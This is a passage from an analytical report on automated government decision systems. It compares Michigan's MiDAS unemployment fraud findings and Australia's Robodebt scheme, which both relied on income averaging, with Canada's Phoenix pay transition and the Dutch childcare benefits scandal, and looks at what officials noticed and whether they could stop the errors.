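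The government plans to replace Phoenix with Dayforce, another commercial product, at a preliminary cost of more than $4.2 billion. That figure excludes what departments will spend on the move. The first three organisations should switch in 2027–28. Before each switch, the department intends to compare old and new pay over several pay periods and to make sure it can return to the old system.

Two of the conditions that hurt Phoenix remain. The government has made slow progress in simplifying its pay rules, and its *Health Check on the Human Resources and Pay Feasibility Project* identified 18 complex gaps in Dayforce that would need policy changes, negotiations with unions or custom software. The department also tightened the timetable in January 2026, bringing the completion date forward by three years to March 2031, and the Auditor General warned that this could leave less time for testing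 and for clearing the backlog. The department's published list of what it is doing differently covers governance, testing, consultation and a phased launch, but does not include a commitment to keep pay advisors in their posts until Dayforce has been shown to pay people correctly.

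## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: decisions with and without an investigator

Many people in Michigan learned of an automated fraud finding against them only when the state began taking money from their wages, whereas Canadian officials whose pay was wrong usually knew on payday. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a rule-based system, has handled the state's unemployment benefits since October 2013. Until August 2015, it also issued fraud findings without an official's decision. Investigators still handled more than a third of the fraud cases, and the state counted those cases separately when it re-examined the findings. This allows a rough comparison between decisions made with and without an official.

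### Layoffs a year before the software

In August 2012 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had about 1,200 workers, according to WNMU-FM's *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (2012). That autumn it laid off about a third of them, leaving about 800. Those laid off were 255 permanent employees and 177 temporary workers hired during the recession, according to CBS News' *Michigan To Cut Staff At Unemployment Offices* (2012).

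The agency blamed the layoffs on federal funding, which falls when fewer people claim. The number of people on benefits had dropped from 537,000 in June 2009 to about 167,000. CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012) reported that about half of US states faced similar funding reductions and had to change their staffing. Michigan officials also said that technology would streamline the work. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*, a case study by a law professor who has represented claimants, gives the software as the main reason for the layoffs. The state had signed the contract for it in August 2011, a year before the layoffs, so managers at least knew it was coming.

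After the layoffs, each worker served about 210 recipients, compared with roughly 450 at the 2009 peak if the agency had about 1,200 workers then, so the remaining staff were not obviously too few by the standards of the recession. But service was already poor. *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees* (Wyant, 2012) reports that staff answered fewer than one in ten of over a million calls in August 2012. One person laid off that month had examined claims for more than two years, but it is unclear how many of the others had worked on fraud.

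The cuts soon affected fraud hearings. DeSantis (2013), in *Employers expect little help from the state in battling phony UI claims*, describes a memo telling staff to skip hearings on smaller claims. After state senators harshly questioned the agency's director, he promised that staff would again attend hearings on claims over $3,500.

### How silence became fraud

Before MiDAS, the agency's questionnaires gave claimants specific facts about the accusation, and officials had to use discretion. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised the agency, urged it to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered the result too punitive. These officials seem to have used their discretion in claimants' favour, whereas Sparks and Jayaram worry about officials who use it against claimants.

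CSG also advised that an examiner should review each decision the software recommended. The agency instead let MiDAS decide many cases alone. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 opinion in a lawsuit by five claimants, sets out how it worked:

1. MiDAS compared a claim with information from the employer. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire.
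2. The claimant had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. If she did not answer, MiDAS recorded that she had deliberately misled the agency.
3. If she did answer, certain multiple-choice options also produced a finding of fraud, even when she stated that she had not meant to give false information.
4. MiDAS issued the finding, usually at night, and demanded the benefits back with a penalty of two to four times the sum.
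5. If she did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent another demand. If she still did not pay, the state took her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS had no way to assess it. On one form, claimants could tick an option saying they had thought they were entitled to benefits because they needed the money. A lawyer for claimants told Bridge Magazine that ticking it led automatically to a fraud finding.

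The questionnaire did not warn people that failing to respond would count against them, and many never saw it. MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years, so it posted some questionnaires to web accounts people had stopped using, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in an earlier opinion.

Fraud cases rose from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014, according to federal data published by Bridge Magazine. They had also risen before MiDAS, from 2,822 in 2009 to 10,535 in 2012. The state had financial reasons to look for more fraud. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, notes that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that auditors had criticised it for missing overpayments and failing to collect penalties.

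### Eight weeks that looked like fraud

Employers often reported wages for a whole quarter, while the agency paid benefits by the week. When the agency had no weekly figures, it divided the quarter's wages evenly among the weeks.

Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first 5 weeks of a 13-week quarter. She then loses her job and claims $300 a week for the other 8 weeks, truthfully reporting no earnings. Averaging spreads her $6,500 over all 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden $500 of earnings in each of the 8 weeks she was out of work. If the agency decides that she was entitled to nothing, it asks for $2,400 in benefits and up to $9,600 in penalties, a total of up to $12,000 before interest.

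The quarterly total is correct, so the software has no arithmetic error to detect. The mistake is treating an average as evidence of what someone earned in a particular week. Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake with annual income.

One claimant's file in the *Cahoo* case recorded wages of exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. An experienced caseworker might well have doubted that anyone's pay was so regular. The identical figures were a warning that the agency did not know when the claimant had earned the money. The file does not show that she was innocent, since she later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy.

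Kevin Grifka, an electrician, had a stronger case. According to a federal lawsuit, he earned $9,407.13 before his layoff and nothing in the rest of the quarter, but MiDAS spread his pay over the whole quarter. He told Bridge Magazine that he took his pay stubs and layoff notice to the agency's office three times, without success. The agency eventually returned everything it had taken. His lawyers argued that anyone who looked at the file could easily have seen the error.

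### What the investigators changed

The state's later review casts some doubt on that argument. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) that it had re-examined 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed a fraud penalty. It reversed 85% of the findings the software had made alone and 44% of those that had gone to an investigator.

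| Group of cases | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only, first batch, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Computer only, final result, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final result, August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

The better-known figure of 93% comes from the first batch of 22,427 cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state found no fraud in 20,965 of them. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then turned to cases in which staff had become involved and contacted the claimant, according to its *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017).

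The 93% and 85% reversal rates are compatible. If the 40,195 computer-only cases include the whole first batch, the agency must have reversed about 74% of the rest. Kohl applies the 93% rate to more than 60,000 determinations, but the final figures imply that the agency reversed about 70% of all the findings it reviewed.

Investigators' findings therefore survived much more often, which is consistent with the argument for keeping officials. However, the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. Investigators may have received cases with better evidence, or cases in which the claimant had replied, and those findings might have held up better whoever made them. If investigators received the harder cases instead, the comparison understates how much they helped.

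The two groups are also hard to separate. In the *Cahoo* files, employees opened some cases and MiDAS then closed them within seconds. An agency witness said that an examiner had decided one claimant's case, although the log showed that the software had issued the findings between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency classified about 28,000 cases as involving staff in May 2017, but three months later it classified 22,589 as involving an investigator.

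The review does not include people whom investigators cleared, because it covered only cases that ended in a penalty. If an investigator looked at ten files, dropped six and made a mistake in two of the other four, her reversal rate would be 50%, even though she had spared six people a false accusation. The review also leaves out 4,955 cases that people had appealed. These probably included many of the weakest findings, but the agency did not separate them into decisions made with and without an investigator.

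Claimants could still owe money after a reversal. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Reversing the fraud finding could reduce what they owed, because someone overpaid $1,000 could owe $1,000 for a mistake or $5,000 for fraud.

This explanation looks incomplete given an earlier progress report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Among cases with staff involvement, 72% of the reversals were of findings based on averaged wages. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed averaging, so reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. In many of these cases, the agency had not shown that the person was overpaid at all.

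This figure also helps explain why the agency reversed so many of the investigators' findings. By then it had reversed 6,872 findings made with staff involvement, nearly 5,000 of them because of averaging. Without those cases, the reversal rate would have been about 20%. Most of the reversals therefore came from a policy that staff followed rather than from mistakes in individual cases.

The court found that staff deciding fraud cases used the same "logic trees" as the software, including the rule that a missing reply meant fraud. An investigator could know that a missing reply proved nothing and still have to record fraud. This makes the 44% hard to interpret as evidence on the third step of the argument, that nobody left inside can tell a wrong output from a right one. Some investigators may not have recognised the errors, while others may have recognised them but had no authority to decide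 differently.

The comparison therefore moderately supports keeping officials involved, but it also gives a strong reason not to rely on their presence alone. Adding investigators would probably have reduced the number of false findings, but abolishing averaging and the rule about silence would probably have reduced it more, with or without extra staff.

### Who noticed, and who could object

Claimants had little chance of noticing the problem early. Jason Doss, a Ford worker, told Bridge Magazine that he first heard of his fraud finding when the state took part of his pay in March 2015. When he reached the agency by phone, staff could tell him only that he owed $84,000.

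Appeal judges recognised errors within seven months of the launch. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes a ruling of 29 April 2014 in favour of a landscaping worker. He had told the agency he had quit his job, but MiDAS accused him of fraud anyway, apparently because it lacked his report. An agency representative conceded at the hearing that the worker had committed no fraud, so at least one official could recognise the error once required to look at the file.

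Missing data were a separate problem from averaging. The agency had trouble moving records from its 30-year-old computer into MiDAS, and MiDAS could not read some documents claimants had faxed. Someone who opened the paper file might have found the missing information, but some old records no longer existed, so even an experienced investigator could not have recovered them.

On paper, claimants could object to the agency itself, an administrative judge, an appeal commission and the state courts. A federal appeals court gave weight to these rights in 2023 when it ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw) that two agency supervisors were immune from the claimants' lawsuit. It noted that the four remaining claimants had been able to appeal before the state took any money.

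Few people used these rights. Appeals resolved only about 7% of the fraud cases from the period, and no judge saw the evidence in the rest. Many people missed the deadline because they did not know about the finding, and the notices did not mention that they could appeal late if they had a good reason.

Appeals also did little to change how the agency decided other cases. A state audit found that judges had upheld only 8% of the agency's fraud findings, against 21% of its other decisions, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*. The backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015. Some managers responded by complaining about the judges. An official in charge of the judges then pressured those who criticised MiDAS, according to records cited in the Detroit Free Press' *Judges feel pressured after blasting Michigan jobless agency*. One judge complained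 that he had been barred from fraud cases.

People inside the agency had noticed too. Steve Gray, a University of Michigan law professor who later ran the agency, told Bridge Magazine that employees warned him in 2014 that the computer was making bad decisions. They had raised the problem with their own managers without result. In 2015 he helped write a letter to the US Department of Labor about innocent people facing fraud charges. Other lawyers sued the state that year, and FOX 17, a local television station, ran a series of reports on people MiDAS had wrongly accused.

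In a 2021 opinion in the *Cahoo* case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes similar warnings from Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit. He testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". It is unclear whether he gave this advice to Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became director in April 2014, or to her predecessor. He later drafted the agency's letter to the Department of Labor defending automated decisions.

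The agency had therefore kept some ability to detect the failure, despite the layoffs. By the summer of 2014 it had judges' rulings and, if Gray's account is right, complaints from its own staff. Yet nobody with the power to stop MiDAS did so for another year. Staff elsewhere had little power to help. The head of the debt collection unit testified that she could not stop a collection, and her staff told callers who asked about their fraud findings to hang up and call customer service.

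Automation removed one chance to catch errors. When officials decided each case, somebody had to look at it before the agency accused the claimant. MiDAS could issue findings overnight, so officials might see a case only if the claimant objected. Managers could still have found the problem by checking a small sample of cases, if the reviewers applied the law rather than the agency's own logic trees.

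### Return to human decisions

Moffet-Massey switched off the automated fraud decisions in August 2015, about 22 months after the launch. She testified that staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. But the vendor, quoted by Kohl, said officials asked to turn the feature off only after it had become "a big enough issue in the papers". Both accounts may be true, since staff had been complaining for some time before the press took an interest.

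The agency did not accept that the automation was at fault. The next month, Moffet-Massey argued to the Department of Labor that the department's rules did not prohibit automated decisions. An agency spokesman later said there was "nothing wrong with the system" and blamed inaccurate information from employers, according to WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*.

Since August 2015, only trained staff have made fraud determinations, though they still use MiDAS. The agency could probably make this change so quickly because investigators had kept doing part of the work. This is evidence against the fifth step of the argument, that delegation becomes hard to reverse, at least where an agency automates only some of its cases. But the speed of the change is little evidence of the quality of the new decisions. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41%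 of all the agency decisions they heard, although some of those decisions may have been made before the change.

The agency took longer to fix how it explained its accusations, which auditors found still needed improvement in April 2016, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). A settlement in February 2017 required the agency to attribute wages to particular weeks, have trained staff review every potential fraud case and delay collection during appeals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The state also banned fraud findings based only on a computer match and cut the maximum penalty from four times the overpayment to the amount of the overpayment.

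The review of old cases ended in August 2017, two years after the shutdown, and the agency began refunding $20.8 million. Compensation for the wider damage, such as bankruptcies and lost homes, took much longer. Grant Bauserman and two other claimants had sued the agency in 2015 for violating their right to due process. The Michigan Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reports that the vote was 4–3, and that the court had never held that people could win damages from the state for such violations.

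In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement of the case for about 3,000 people, almost ten years after the landscaping worker won his appeal. Kohl wrote that year that the agency was still taking wages and tax refunds from some people MiDAS had wrongly accused, because they had missed the 30-day deadline and the findings against them were legally final.

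## Australia's Robodebt: staff noticed and were overruled

Before any letters went out, Australian officials warned that the welfare debt scheme that became known as Robodebt, which was much like Michigan's, would be unlawful. The government ran it anyway from July 2015 to November 2019 and demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. Robodebt made the same averaging mistake as MiDAS. It spread a year's earnings evenly over fortnights.

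A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces a long extract from its report, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has released an official summary of each chapter. The Department of Human Services paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law.

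### What officers checked before 2015

People on income support reported their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit depended on that fortnight's earnings. The Department of Human Services compared these reports with the annual figures that employers gave the tax office. A mismatch could indicate an overpayment or have an innocent explanation, so compliance officers investigated. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment.

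In 2015 the government decided to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years. At 20,000 a year, this would have taken the officers 43 years. The new scheme saved time by removing most of their work.

| Step | Before 2015 | Online system, from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Officers took the files most likely to show an overpayment | The department pursued discrepancies by the hundred thousand |
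| Looking for an explanation | An officer read the file and contacted the recipient | A letter told the recipient to go online and explain |
| Finding missing pay details | The officer required them from the employer | The recipient had to find them, or the software averaged the employer's total |
| Raising a debt | An officer decided, after these checks | The software raised it and could add a 10% penalty |

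From September 2016 the department sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of reviews it had previously done in a year. The comparison is rough, because sending a letter takes far less work than completing a review. Much of the remaining work fell on recipients, who had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. A legal centre told a Senate committee that the department was "transferring the cost of administration", according to the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*.

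The officers' way of choosing cases had also been useful. The Commission thought the files officers had already reviewed had probably yielded most of the money people owed. The software therefore mostly worked through files that had looked less promising.

The scheme's use of averaging was unlawful because the law required the department to consider what people had actually earned each fortnight. Officers had sometimes averaged earnings before 2015, but usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the person's income was regular.

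The department's staff began raising debts by hand from averaged figures in July 2015, and the online system replaced this manual process a year later. The unlawful practice therefore began while officers were still handling the files.

### Objections before the scheme began

The idea came from managers in Human Services' compliance branch, who were under pressure to find savings. They told the Commission they had seen no conflict with the law because the department had "always" used averaging. They had misread a legal provision that allowed it only in specific circumstances. Their familiarity with the practice may have made the problem harder for them to see.

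The department had evidence before the scheme began that averaging did not work. In 2014 it compared debts calculated from averages with debts calculated manually, and just over 95% were different. The figure does not show how large the differences were, but it should have worried anyone planning to use the method hundreds of thousands of times.

Officials at Social Services recognised the legal problem almost at once. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) quotes David Mason, an acting director of policy at the department, who wrote in November 2014 that the method "does not accord with legislation". The department's lawyers also warned that debts based on averages might be inconsistent with the law. In January 2015 another manager, Andrew Whitecross, strongly advised Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, against the proposal. Wilson was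 already concerned, and her department told Human Services that the plan would need new legislation.

Human Services responded by changing how it described the plan. Its officials removed references to averaging from the papers, and the proposal that went to ministers stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved it in March 2015 as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

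Social Services had objected through the proper channel and might have thought it had succeeded, since the proposal no longer mentioned averaging. The Commission accepted Wilson's evidence that she did not know Human Services would go ahead with averaging, but concluded that she had avoided asking too closely. It also found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, should have asked why the final proposal said no legislation was needed when he had received an earlier brief saying the opposite.

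A 2015 trial was another warning, because about 60% of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than it had assumed. Many people would receive debts based on averages only because they had not replied. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, but a senior manager stopped it before it reached her. The Commission thought someone might have told her the results in person.

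### Colleen Taylor and the recipients

Colleen Taylor was a compliance officer near the end of a 32-year career (Coade, 2024, *Colleen Taylor*). In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk that the new process did not gather enough information to investigate a discrepancy properly. She complained that officers had to ignore evidence that a person owed nothing, and wrote, "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act." She then took her concerns to her director.

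Taylor raised these concerns several months before the online system started, while officers were still processing cases by hand. Her warnings are good evidence that an experienced official who handles files can recognise a faulty rule. They also show that such an official may have no power to change it.

A year later, Campbell assured staff that the way the department assessed income and calculated debts had not changed. Taylor wrote directly to her that it had changed dramatically. The Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns or those of another whistle-blower. Taylor retired in July 2017, The Canberra Times reports, and later received a national honour for her service to public administration.

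Others noticed too. Karen Harfield, who managed compliance at Human Services, knew by about September 2016 that the department was averaging income for more people than it had intended, according to The New Daily's *Top staff ‘resistant’ to Robodebt overhaul* (2022). New Matilda's *Robo-debt And Denial* (2017) cites a source inside Centrelink who said in December that the system would send letters to people whose benefits had probably been correct. Johnson (2023) reports that anonymous frontline workers later told the Commission that they and their bosses had known the debts were illegal. The Commission cautioned that the staff who gave evidence might not be typical.

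Recipients noticed the problem within about three months of the full launch. By late January 2017 the online system had raised debts based on averages against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with. Some first heard of their debt from a collection agency, and the notices did not explain how the department had calculated it. But so many people received demands at once that newspapers and social media soon carried many of their stories. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister for human services in December 2016 to explain why averaging produced wrong debts.

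The minister, Alan Tudge, made the system easier to use but kept income averaging in place. The government attacked its critics in the media, and the Commission found that Tudge had abused his power by using information about recipients to discourage criticism. By July 2017 he knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families believed the scheme had contributed, but he did not order a full review.

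Macdonald and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet record several other warnings that had little effect.

| Date | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | The acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging | The Commission found that Campbell told officials to stop work on it |
| First half of 2017 | PricewaterhouseCoopers, a consulting firm, drafted a critical report on the scheme | The Commission found that Campbell decided the department should not receive it |
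| July 2017 | A tax office director asked how Human Services was using tax data and told it to stop until he had an assurance | The data matching continued |
| July 2017 | The barrister Peter Hanks told a law conference that averaging was unlawful | Campbell received a summary but took no action |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible | The department paid the bill but did not finalise the opinion or act on it |

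Clayton Utz gave its opinion partly because of the persistence of Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services. She had doubted since early 2017 that averaging was lawful, but her managers refused her first request for outside advice. After a more senior colleague came to share her doubts, Lumley instructed the lawyers, and she later compiled a folder of all the legal opinions on the scheme. She also asked what had happened to the Clayton Utz opinion, but by December 2018 nobody was doing anything with it.

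### How the Ombudsman came to clear the scheme

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had the best early opportunity to stop Robodebt. His office began an investigation in January 2017 and asked both departments whether the scheme complied with the law.

Officials from Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff that month and did not mention their lawyers' 2014 advice. The department then obtained a new opinion from one of the lawyers who had worked on that advice. It approved averaging as a last resort if the recipient had not supplied better information. The Commission found that the new opinion was wrong and that the lawyer had written it under pressure from a colleague. When the Ombudsman's staff asked for earlier advice, officials sent both opinions with the false explanation that Human Services had changed the proposal since 2014.

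The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, published in April 2017, noted that software now did work compliance officers had done by hand. It criticised technical problems but concluded that the system's rules reflected the law and produced accurate debts from the available information. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

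The Commission criticised the Ombudsman for not using his legal powers to compel answers and for not obtaining his own legal advice. In 2019 his office drafted a section on legality for a second report, but the Ombudsman removed it after Renée Leon, by then the head of Human Services, told him the legal position was "not uncertain".

This complicates the case for keeping experts, because officials who know a system well enough to correct its faults also know which documents to withhold from an outside investigator. Stephen Geskey likewise defended Michigan's system after advising against its fraud rules.

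### Tribunal rulings that stayed private

Recipients could challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He directed Human Services to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the power to obtain.

Human Services did not appeal the ruling. It followed the tribunal's directions in such cases but continued averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so other recipients could not use Carney's reasoning and other tribunal members might not hear of it. In 2018 a government lawyer noted that appealing a similar ruling would make the legal question public.

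When Leon, the department's new leader, learned of one of Carney's rulings in early 2018, she wrote to her chief lawyer, Annette Musolino, "Did we make an error?" Musolino wrongly replied that the department had not. She knew that a year earlier its lawyers had found no convincing argument for averaging.

Someone from the Ombudsman's office told the Commission that people on welfare did not have the means to take the matter to the tribunal or the Federal Court, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023).

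Averaging ended only after two Federal Court cases. The first applicant, Ms Masterton, sued in February 2019. The government's lawyers advised the following month that averaging could not establish her debt. Human Services used other evidence to recalculate the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. Deanna Amato brought the second case in June.

By then Human Services had agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on important legal questions. He concluded on 24 September 2019 that averaged tax data could not prove a debt unless other evidence showed that the person's earnings were regular. The department's minister learned of this advice only five weeks later. On 19 November he announced that the government would stop raising debts based on averages alone, and the court made a declaration to the same effect in Amato's case.

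The Solicitor-General confirmed the concern that Mason and the Social Services lawyers had raised five years earlier. Their warnings had stayed inside the government, where managers could ignore or rewrite them. The government acted on the Solicitor-General's opinion when it had no properly arguable defence and faced a public ruling by a judge.

### Did automation still matter?

Robodebt contradicts the third step of the argument, that nobody left inside the agency can tell when an output is wrong. Frontline officers, policy staff and lawyers recognised the problem, some before the scheme raised its first debt. Their managers received the warnings and continued anyway, so hiring more experts would probably have led to more warnings but changed little. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials also kept pursuing families after an internal warning from a lawyer.

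Officials' power to refuse did not protect recipients either. Anonymous officials told the Commission that they felt silenced, and some left the public service. The tax office could perhaps have stopped the scheme by withholding its data, but it kept supplying it. An Australian Public Service Commission taskforce examined the conduct of officials involved and concluded that almost all of them "failed to challenge the status quo as concerns emerged over time". This suggests that open refusal is rare, even when a programme is unlawful and some officials suspect that it is.

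Ministers pressed hard for savings and campaigned against welfare cheating, although fraud was rare. Robodebt was already unlawful in its first year, when it was still manual, so a manual scheme under the same ministers and managers would probably have been unlawful too.

But automation greatly increased the number of people affected. Under the old rules, a compliance officer could stop a false debt by phoning an employer. The online system removed that opportunity in most cases. The department also deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off its letters and told officers to direct callers to the website. Officers could still suspect that a debt was wrong, but they had fewer ways to act on that suspicion, whether or not the department dismissed any staff.

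Automation also changed who spoke to recipients. The department had expected most people to settle their cases online. When they could not, it had to hire many temporary employees, and in 2018 it began using workers from labour-hire companies because the government did not want to employ more public servants. Leon described difficulties with this arrangement, and some staff said they had not had enough training and feared giving people wrong advice. As in Indiana, managers found it easier to add staff quickly than to replace experience.

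In early 2017, after the public outcry, the department required a manual step before the system calculated a debt from averages. About 80% of the letters it had sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt once it had finished its review, compared with about 52% under the revised system. Some people may have avoided a false debt because staff were more involved, but the department changed other things at the same time and may have selected different cases.

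It still used averaging for 52% to 66% of debts over the next three financial years. As in Michigan, adding staff may have prevented some errors, but the staff still had to apply an unlawful rule.

The Royal Commission concluded that the automation at the start of the scheme, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". This is consistent with the evidence that officials noticed the problem. Automation took away their opportunity to correct individual cases and let the department make the same mistake much faster.

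### Consequences for officials

Years after the scheme ended, the public service taskforce found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct a total of 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Campbell was responsible for 12 of the breaches, including creating a culture that prevented people from raising problems properly.

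The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015 proposal for Cabinet. Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, two years after she had herself raised concerns about averaging.

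The other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. They were Campbell, Morrison, Musolino and Catherine Halbert, another senior official at Social Services. The anti-corruption body did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because it lacked the admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors could not have used some of the key admissions in court.

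### Refunds and compensation

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund everyone who had repaid a debt based wholly or partly on averages. It refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another $1.751 billion in debts. The scheme also lost money. The government had budgeted for savings of $4.772 billion, but the Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved $406 million and cost $971 million to run and wind up.

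Recipients received compensation for the harm separately, through a class action against the government. A first settlement paid them about $112 million in 2022. Their lawyers later appealed that settlement, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Refunds and compensation together come to about $1.33 billion, not counting the cancelled debts. The government will also pay $13.5 million in legal costs and up to $60 million to administer the new settlement.

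About 125,000 people registered for a share of the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). A notice from the Federal Court of Australia (2025) described a plan to give $71.25 million to the company that financed the lawsuit and leave $403.55 million for claimants, an average of about $3,200 per registered person if all were eligible. The lawyers expect people who chose a fixed sum to be paid by March 2027, but payments to those who asked for an individual assessment will not start until mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped income averaging.

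### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation. People could seek review of automated decisions, agencies would explain in plain language how they used automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also suggested a body with the power to audit automated systems.

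The Commission also recommended that agencies consult frontline staff when designing programmes and respond to their feedback. It wanted senior executives at Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, to spend some time in frontline service. Frontline work might help executives who do not know how a system treats people. It would probably have helped less at Human Services, where managers had already received Taylor's warnings and ignored them, unless meeting recipients had made those warnings harder to dismiss.

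Some of the less prominent recommendations match the failures more closely. Officials would have to attach legal advice to proposals for Cabinet, the tribunal would publish important first-level rulings, and departments would have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had implemented the changes to the budget process and to agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman. These reforms would make a warning harder to hide, but they depend on somebody noticing the problem first.

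Reform of automated decision-making has been slower. The Australian Government said it would put humans "back at the centre of human services", and it accepted 56 of the recommendations fully or in principle. But it promised only to consider the legal framework and the audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) describes a public consultation that ended in January 2025. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing the framework in July 2026.

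Guidance for officials who prepare legislation is already stricter. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) states that a system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. Robodebt's averaging had no such authority. However, this requirement would not by itself reveal a faulty rule in a system Parliament had authorised.

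Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026. It would put the Commission's two recommendations on automation into law, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). The Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* reports that the bill would allow people to overrule a computer's decision, but that the government was unlikely to support it while working on its own. More than three years after the Commission reported, Australia still had no general law on automated decisions.

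In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney, a former tribunal member, argues that the planned reforms offer individuals better protection but do little about the structural reasons why governments build harmful systems.

Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that the employment department planned to resume some of the most severe automated welfare penalties in late October. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of software errors and failures to apply the law. The department says it is changing the software and improving staff guidance and training, but welfare advocates say the government has not shown how it has fixed the unlawful decisions.

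## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: officials reviewed the cases and the harm continued

Robodebt's online system took most cases away from the officers who might have stopped a false debt. In the Netherlands, officials kept checking suspicious childcare benefit claims by hand, but the tax administration still wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. A risk-scoring model picked some of the files, but officials decided what to do with them. The scandal became public in 2018, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

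### One missing signature

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. It covers a third of the bill for high-income families and up to 96% for low-income families. The Benefits division of the tax administration pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement afterwards, so it is normal for some parents to owe a little back.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), drawing on a 2020 parliamentary inquiry, describes how a small mistake could leave a parent with a large debt. If a parent had not signed the childcare contract, or had paid her share of the bill late or only in part, the division could reclaim everything it had paid her and stop the benefit.

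Suppose two families each have a childcare bill of €12,000, and each leaves €180 of its own share unpaid.

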